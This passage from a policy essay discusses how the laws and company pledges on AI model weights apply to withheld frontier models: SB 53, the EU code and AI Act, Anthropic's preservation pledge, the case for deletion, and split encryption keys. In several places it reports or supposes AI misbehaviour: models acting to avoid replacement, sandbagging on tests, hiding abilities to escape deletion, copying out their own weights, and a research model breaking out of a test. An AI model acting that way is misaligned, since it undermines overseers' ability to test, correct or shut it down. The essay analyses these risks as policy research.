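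The injury may come long after the theft, and the developer may by then be unable to connect the two. Developers must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft is not an incident under the weights clause until someone has been hurt, so on a literal reading, developers don't have to warn anyone under this rule before the first injury. A separate clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, so a stolen model that did $2 billion of damage on its own could count even if nobody was injured.

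There is some reason for a narrow definition, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and an office that received a report of every such mistake might overlook serious incidents. But California could have avoided this problem by requiring reports only when someone copies weights out of the developer's systems, which should be rare enough for the office to handle.

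SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which a theft also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. The chapter protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, who probably include many of the people who guard weights. If they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, they can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer may not retaliate. This protection also applies at developers without revenue, but it does not require any developer to report a theft.

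SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer would break the law by concealing a theft of weights that caused a death, but it would not face a fine under the act.

### The case for a revenue threshold

California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with few staff has more trouble writing frameworks and regular risk summaries than one with a legal department. Revenue is also easy to check. A developer knows last year's figure before it starts training, but it could dispute a model's potential danger with a regulator for months. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California might then need further laws.

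The main objection is that the computation threshold already excludes most small firms. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. A laboratory that can pay for this can also afford to describe its security. If its model is as good as any on sale, the laboratory is at the frontier even if it has no customers.

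The case for a revenue threshold gets stronger as computation gets cheaper, because more firms will pass 10²⁶ operations with models well behind the best, and the threshold will spare them paperwork that does little for safety. But it still works poorly for frontier laboratories funded by investors rather than revenue. California could include them by classifying a developer as large if either its revenue or its spending on training passed a certain amount.

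SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department should aim for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" developers, which would include a company with billions from investors and no sales. But it must also consider how simple a definition is and how easily outsiders can check it, which favours a definition based on revenue over one based on private funding.

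### What the EU code requires

The EU code, published in July 2025, is much more specific about security than SB 53. It applies to companies that choose to sign it and have a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which roughly means a model with frontier capabilities. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop.

The security goal under the EU code must cover insiders and a team of outsiders without state backing. The code equates that team to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure already in place. This is a far weaker attacker than the one in the SL5 draft. A signatory must also consider any other attackers it expects. For a held-back frontier model these should include states, but the company makes that judgement itself before explaining to the AI Office how its defences meet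 the goal.

The AI Office's list of protections for unreleased weights includes several that would help with a study-only model:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage;
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the weights decrypted only in temporary memory;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access;
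- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces that have access to the weights.

The register would help a developer keep track of old training copies it might otherwise forget. The code also calls for background checks on staff with access and for limiting access through less protected interfaces to as few people as possible. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This flexibility could help interpretability teams, whose programs need to read the weights directly.

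Signatories to the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must report even if nobody was hurt, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

### When the protections can end

The code's security commitment lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or "securely deleted". The glossary does not define secure deletion, but on any sensible reading a company would have to destroy every usable copy, including backups, and the register would show where those copies are. The company can choose to delete the weights or keep guarding them. SB 53 sets no similar end point, so a large developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights for as long as it has them.

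The commitment also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, since a thief could get the better model for free. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the code would stop protecting many unreleased models within a year.

It is unclear how to compare two models with different strengths. A withheld model could fall behind an open one in general ability but remain better at hacking for a few more months. A developer that looked only at general benchmarks might then relax its defences while the model was still worth stealing. Under a safer interpretation, the developer would keep the protections until an open model had overtaken the withheld one in every dangerous ability.

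The exemption also does not specify who must have published the better model. If a frontier model leaked, as LLaMA did, its weights would be available for download, and other companies could argue that the code no longer required them to protect any weaker model.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model kept for study

Companies that do not sign the code can use other adequate means to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. But if the Act doesn't apply to a model, its developer has no duty under the Act to secure the weights.

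Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market. According to Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the duties begin once a model is on the market, and models used before then only for research, development and prototyping do not count as general-purpose models. The most natural reading is that a model nobody ever offers to others stays outside the Act.

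The same recital also supports the opposite view. If a company builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats such models as outside the exception, though the Commission's interpretations do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

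Much therefore depends on whether studying a model counts as putting an AI system into service. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company can put a system into service by using it itself in the EU, but calls the whole question open. Recital 97 distinguishes a model from a system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. Weights loaded for interpretability measurements are arguably still a model. If the laboratory adds a chat window so that its staff can use the model for their work, the result looks much more like a system in service.

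The EU AI Act also excludes models developed and used purely for scientific research. According to *Recital 25*, the Act should respect the freedom of science. Pistillo considers this exclusion narrow because both the training and the use of the model must serve science alone. A model that helps to develop products does not qualify.

Pistillo separates scientific research from product research with two tests borrowed from EU chemicals law, the scale of the work and its purpose. That law's scientific exemption covers work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo suggests that model organisms and models trained for interpretability research would pass both tests. A frontier model's size need not disqualify it, since Pistillo points out that science can be done on a large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose may be the harder test for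 microscope AI, because what researchers learn from the model might improve a company's next product.

A microscope model trained from scratch for study therefore has a good claim to the exclusion. Claude Mythos Preview would not have a good claim, because Anthropic also supplied it to partners for security work. A company that trains a model as a product and later keeps it for study also has a weak claim, because it did not develop the model specifically for science.

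The EU rules are more likely to cover research variants of commercial models than models trained separately for study. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a helpful-only version of a chatbot sold in the EU is part of a model already on the market. A developer might claim the research exclusion for a model organism made from that chatbot, but it would have to explain how a model it also sells could exist solely for science. The rules may therefore protect a variant that gives a thief little more than the product does, but not a more dangerous model from a separate training run.

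According to the guidelines, the Commission removed several models trained by academic groups and research non-profits from its list of examples because they did not represent what the Act should cover. Those models used fewer than 10²³ operations, so their removal is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a frontier model used for non-commercial research. Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital government, reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on the research exemptions.

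### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory in California has no revenue but has raised $2 billion by selling shares to investors, none of whom controls it. It trains a model from scratch on general text, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds that the model is more capable than anything on sale. Forty researchers in California study the model, and nobody else uses it. In March a thief copies the weights.

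Under SB 53 the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from the model or retaliate against protected whistleblowers. It does not have to describe how it secures the weights. When it discovers the theft in April, it has no duty to report it, because nobody has been hurt.

If a criminal uses the stolen copy to make a poison that injures three people, the laboratory must report the theft within 15 days of learning of the connection. If it does not, it breaks the law but does not face SB 53's civil penalty.

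The AI Act almost certainly does not apply, because the laboratory has not offered the model in the EU and nobody there uses it. The answers change if the laboratory has a different owner or uses the model differently.

| Version of the case | Must it describe its weight security under SB 53? | Must it secure the weights under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | No | Almost certainly not |
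| Some of the researchers study the model in Paris | No | Probably not, because of the research exclusion |
| The Paris staff also use it to develop a future product | No | Arguably yes |
| A company with $10 billion in revenue controls the laboratory, and all study is in California | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| That company makes a research variant of a frontier model it sells in the EU | Yes | Probably yes |

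In the fourth version, the laboratory counts as large because of its parent's revenue, so it has to publish and follow a framework. The weights clause still would not require it to report the theft in April. A laboratory that had signed the EU code and was applying it to this model would have had five days to report the theft.

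## Anthropic's pledge to keep weights and the case for deleting them

A company that has finished studying a model can remove most of the risk of theft by destroying the weights. Under the EU code, secure deletion also ends the company's duty to guard them. Anthropic, however, has promised to keep the weights of most of the models it uses.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of its models for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge covers every model it has released to the public and "all models that are deployed for significant internal use moving forward".

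Anthropic gave four reasons for its pledge. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced by a newer version when they had no other way to object. Some users value a particular model even after a better one comes out. Researchers can still learn a lot from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which retirement might affect.

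The promise is cheap to keep because Anthropic only has to store files. It still retires old models because the cost of offering models to customers grows roughly in proportion to how many it offers. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to keep the record with the weights. It did not promise to act on any preferences a model expresses.

### Changes since the pledge

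*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, repeated the promise but made an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also said Anthropic would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist. By August 2026 Anthropic had not added the exception to its original announcement, so the two published versions of the promise differ.

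Anthropic also retired Claude Opus 3 that January but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company made no promise to do the same for other models. In December 2026, it still cited the pledge on *Model deprecations*, its list of current and past models, and said there that it hoped to make past models publicly available again at some point.

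### Whether a model kept for study counts

Anthropic has not defined "significant internal use". Claude Mythos Preview very probably qualifies, because Anthropic's staff used it for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic deprecated the model in June 2026 and has not set a retirement date. The pledge therefore seems to require Anthropic to keep the model's weights for as long as the company exists, even though it considered the model too dangerous for general release.

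It is less clear whether the pledge covers a model that only researchers examine. Deploying a model usually means using it to do work, while an interpretability team mostly studies the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* words the pledge slightly more broadly, covering models "used significantly internally". But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, so it may not have had research models in mind when it chose that wording.

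In ordinary English, a predictor that forty researchers study for two years is in significant use, while a model organism that three people use for two weeks is not. Anthropic's reasons for the pledge also support including the predictor, except for harm to users, which doesn't apply. The predictor is kept for its research value, and any welfare it has doesn't depend on having customers. Anthropic will have to decide the many cases in between, and outsiders may never learn what it decides.

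The pledge's wording matters more now than it did in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). The pledge can cover a model held back by the pause only if Anthropic uses that model internally.

### OpenAI's practice

No other leading developer seems to have made a comparable pledge. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. His remark concerned only GPT-4 and set no general policy.

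OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a later model with devoted users, from ChatGPT in February 2026. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked the company to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One campaigner complained that OpenAI considered the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock up forever. An outdated model can still be worth protecting, since its weights can be useful to a rival.

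In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it kept the weights. Safety researchers would want them to find out how the model became more deceptive, but anyone who stole them would have a very capable agent that OpenAI itself does not trust.

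### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds most of Anthropic's reasons persuasive but thinks the company probably should not have made the pledge. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), he imagines people discovering that a Claude model already on the market for some time is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it is good at making biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. He considers this plausible because tests before release are unreliable. A capable model can deliberately do badly on them, and users have often found new abilities months after a release.

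Anthropic would then need to shut the model down at once. Häggström suggests that its data centres should have sprinklers filled with petrol. He says keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He argues that Anthropic ought to break its promise to keep the weights in that situation, and that it should not have made the promise if the situation is likely enough.

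The objection is even stronger for a withheld frontier model, whose developer may know from the start that it is dangerous. But a model that nobody is running cannot copy itself, although a related model with access to the files could try to copy it. It can still be stolen, because a thief needs only the file. So once the company has switched the model off, the case for deletion depends mostly on how well the company can guard the file. That is much easier when nobody is using the file than when researchers load it every day.

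Häggström also rejects Anthropic's first reason. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should never have built that AI. This is a good argument against training such a model, but it is less useful to a company that already has one.

### A firm promise or one with exceptions

In *Model weight preservation* (2026), the philosopher Bradford Saad considers the reply to Häggström that an ironclad promise to keep weights might make it easier to make deals with AI systems whose aims differ from ours. A model that expects its makers to delete it once they discover its aims has little to lose by deceiving them, but it has a reason to cooperate if it expects them to store it and perhaps run it again. Saad also quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that future models will know how companies treated earlier ones and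 will base their expectations on that.

Saad is nevertheless fairly convinced by Häggström. He doubts that an absolute promise is credible, and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. A capable model could foresee that a company would break an absolute promise in an emergency, or that a government would force it to. Suppose, for illustration, that a model sees a 30% chance that the company will honour an absolute promise, and an 80% chance that it will honour one covering nine cases in ten. If the model expects deletion otherwise, it would put its chance of preservation at 30% under the absolute promise and 72% under the limited one.

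If a company makes an exception and deletes any model it finds extremely dangerous, a model that wants to survive has a motive to hide its abilities, and Häggström already worries that tests miss hidden abilities. The company could reduce this motive by promising to store dangerous models offline and delete them only if it cannot protect even the stored file or the law requires deletion. Anthropic's exception for "extreme cases" does not make clear whether dangerous abilities alone would be enough for deletion.

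There is little evidence on whether such promises change how models behave. Anthropic's evidence about shutdown avoidance comes from fictional scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its continued existence by ethical means and misbehaved when the test left it no other option. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. The pledge might explain this difference, as might ordinary changes in training, but Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company.

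### Whether a stored file protects a model's welfare

Saad is sceptical that keeping the weights would help an AI system that could be harmed. He compares weights with DNA. If someone stored a person's DNA and later used it to create happy people with the same genes, the original person would still be dead. Unlike DNA, weights contain most of a model's psychology, but Saad does not think this difference answers his objection. If a person died and had an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy, the double's survival would not mean that the person had survived.

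Part of the difficulty is deciding what could have welfare, which might be the model in general, the copy running on a particular machine, or a single conversation. One stored file preserves the model but not the machines or the conversations. Saad asked three AI models to estimate the costs for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their estimates were under $100 a year for storing one copy, and one million to a hundred million times as much for preserving all the hardware the model runs on.

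Saad suggests some cheaper improvements, such as keeping the original machine's copy, from which all the others descend, and asking models what they prefer. Some instances of Claude told him they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. He values the pledge mainly as a precedent, because it gets companies used to acting carefully towards systems that might matter morally.

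Tessera and Janus (2025) take a firmer position in *On Deprecations*, arguing that companies should not retire models at all while so much is uncertain, because retirement is at least partly irreversible. This argument applies more strongly to deletion, since a company can bring back a retired model if it still has the weights. But theft is irreversible too, so the argument does not settle what to do with a dangerous model. If models have welfare, a thief could also mistreat thousands of running copies, which is a reason to guard the weights well or not keep them.

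### Repeating results and investigating harm

The scientific reasons for keeping weights are less speculative. If a laboratory publishes a surprising finding about a model that nobody else has and then deletes the model, nobody can repeat the experiment. Training a new model by the same method might not reproduce the feature the researchers found, because training normally starts from random numbers and would produce different weights. Researchers also could not use a better interpretability tool invented in 2030 to study a model deleted in 2027.

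Investigators may need a model after something has gone wrong. Several families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, 量子位 reports. An expert testing such a claim would want the exact version the user talked to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. A company that keeps only the last version of each model loses short-lived versions like that one.

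A study-only model has no users to harm, but it can still break out of a test, as OpenAI's internal research model did when it got into Hugging Face in July 2026. To find out why, engineers may need to rerun the model under the same conditions. The original weights would also help a developer identify a stolen copy, even one the thief had retrained or rounded.

Saved answers and measurements can meet some of these needs without the weights. They are enough to recheck a calculation, but not to ask the model a new question.

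### How the risk of theft adds up

Nobody knows the yearly risk that a model's weights will be stolen, but suppose it is 2%. The chance that the weights stay safe for ten years is then 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the chance of a theft within the decade is 18%. If better protection reduced the yearly risk to 0.2%, the chance of a theft within the decade would be 2%.

A later theft usually does less harm, because other developers release models that are just as good. Suppose that a theft in the first year would do 1,000 units of harm, and that this figure halves each year. The expected harm over the decade is then

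Σ 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ × 1,000 × 0.5ᵏ, for k from 0 to 9

or about 39 units. Without the halving it would be 183, so the halving reduces it to about a fifth.

| Yearly risk of theft | Risk over ten years | Expected harm if harm stays constant | Expected harm if harm halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 183 | 39 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 20 | 4 |

More than half of the 39 units comes from the first year, when researchers most need the model. Deleting the weights after three years of study avoids only 4.6 units, and moving them instead to storage with a yearly risk of 0.2% avoids 4.1 of those 4.6. Because deletion avoids only 0.5 units more than storage, even a modest chance that someone will need the weights could justify keeping them.

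The result changes if the harm does not shrink. A model that could design a new pathogen might stay dangerous for a long time, especially if every developer with a similar model also withheld it. With constant harm, deletion after three years saves 13 units more than good storage does. The yearly risk may also rise, since attackers get better tools and companies tend to lose interest in guarding old files.

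### What deletion cannot do

Ordinary deletion usually removes only the computer's record of where a file is. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives also move data to spread wear, and can leave old pieces where normal software cannot reach them. To destroy weights reliably, a company has to use the drive's own secure erase function, physically destroy the drive, or, if it had already encrypted the weights, destroy the key.

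A developer that deletes a model also has to find every copy. If there are 30 copies of a large model on training machines, backups and researchers' disks, and the developer has a 99% chance of having recorded each one, the chance that it has missed at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With three copies it would be 3%. The search has to include helpful-only versions and versions with rounded weights. If a spy has already taken a copy, deletion destroys only the developer's own copies, which are the best means of recognising the stolen one.

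For the same reason, a company can't fully prove that it has deleted a model. An inspector who watches a disk being shredded still can't confirm that no other copy exists. The most convincing evidence is a complete record of every copy made since training began, ideally from a site where the weights were hard to copy out. A record started on the day of deletion is weak evidence because it misses any copies made earlier.

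A developer that deletes a model's weights still has the data, code and engineers, and could train an equivalent model in a few months, or a stronger one. If Anthropic discovered that a Claude model was extremely dangerous, a successor made by similar methods would probably be dangerous too. Deleting the older model while the newer one stayed in use would therefore do little to reduce the total risk. Deletion would still help against a thief who could steal the weights but could not afford to train a model.

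Finally, the company cannot undo deletion if it later needs the weights. How much this matters depends on how hard the model is to remake. A team can remake a small model organism from an open-weight model in a few hours if it has saved the data and settings. The new weights would not be identical, but they would be close enough for most experiments. Remaking a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

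### Offline storage and split keys

A commenter on *On model weight preservation* suggested letting safety researchers study a dangerous model for a limited time in an offline, maximum-security facility, then deleting it permanently. Such a facility would resemble an SL5 site. Once the study has ended, the company can store the weights more simply by encrypting them, putting the disks in a safe and switching off every machine that ran the model.

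A thief then needs both the disks and the key. An encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, so no limit on outgoing data would prevent its theft, and a dishonest employee could copy it onto a slip of paper. The key has to stay well away from the disks, preferably in a hardware module that never releases it.

The company can also split the key among several people or organisations. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to do this in 1979. If any three of five holders should be able to recover the key, a computer draws a random curve of the form y = key + bx + cx² and gives each holder one point on it. Three points determine the curve, and therefore the key. Two points fit a curve for every possible key, so they reveal nothing. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

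Suppose each of the five holders has an independent 1% chance per year of having their point stolen. The chance that a thief collects at least three within ten years is about 0.75%. If the holders replace all five points every year with points on a new curve for the same key, and destroy the old ones, a thief has to steal three in the same year. The chance over the decade falls to about 0.01%.

Those numbers depend on the holders being independent. If all five work for the developer, one government might pressure them all, or one insider might know where they all keep their points. Holders in different organisations and countries are safer. They could also outlast the developer, which would help Anthropic keep its promise to try to preserve weights if the company closes. But the developer could no longer open its own file without the holders' permission.

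Splitting the key protects the file only while it stays encrypted. When three holders agree to a new study, they reassemble the key on some machine, and the weights are as exposed as before.

Long storage also brings practical problems. Disks fail, so the company has to copy the file to new ones every few years. It also has to save the model's architecture and software, which may take a lot of work to run on future machines. Encryption can weaken, and a thief who copies the encrypted file today can keep it until it becomes possible to decrypt. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for this kind of storage. The full cipher has more rounds of scrambling and remains secure, but a file meant to last as long as the company may eventually need re-encrypting.

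### Review dates and destroying the keys

Researchers can nearly always think of one more experiment, so a decision to delete the weights "when the study ends" may never take effect. A company can avoid this by setting a review date when it first stores the model. If it deletes the weights on that date unless someone makes a case for keeping them, it will sometimes lose a model that a future researcher would have wanted. But if the default is to keep them, most reviews will probably change nothing.

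The reviewers should include someone outside the research team, and they need to know how the model compares with the best open-weight models in each dangerous ability. If Anthropic's pledge covers the model, the reviewers could normally decide only how to store the weights, because deletion would require an extreme case.

Destroying the encryption key is the quickest way to delete weights. It immediately makes every copy encrypted with that key useless, including forgotten backups. The effect is similar to that of Häggström's petrol sprinklers, but no fire is needed. The company should still wipe the disks it can find, because unencrypted copies are unaffected and the encrypted files might become readable if the cipher is broken decades later.

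If a key is split among five holders so that any three can recover it, it is permanently lost only once three of them destroy their shares. One or two holders who panic cannot destroy the model. But in an emergency, the company would have to reach three holders quickly, perhaps in different time zones.

### Which models suit which course

| Course | Facts about the model that favour it |
|---|---|
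| Keep it ready to use | Study is still active, or anyone can already download an equally capable model |
| Offline encrypted storage | Study has finished, but others may need to check the results or investigate harm |
| A key split among several holders | The model is still far ahead of public ones, and nobody needs it often |
| A fixed review date | Its danger should fall within a few years, and its future research value is uncertain |
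| Destroying the keys | Its danger is severe and lasting, little remains to learn from it, and every known copy is encrypted |

A company can combine the middle three options. All three would suit Claude Mythos Preview once Anthropic retires it, since many outsiders have relied on its results and its lead in hacking should shrink. Destroying the model's keys would break the pledge, and it would achieve little if Anthropic kept its equally dangerous successors in daily use.

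Deletion makes more sense for an institute that is running out of money. If it can no longer pay for guards or a safe, it may no longer be able to achieve the 0.2% in the example, and an abandoned file could be riskier than one in daily use. The institute should first try to find another holder who can protect the weights. If nobody suitable will take them, it should destroy the keys while it still has staff who know where the copies are.
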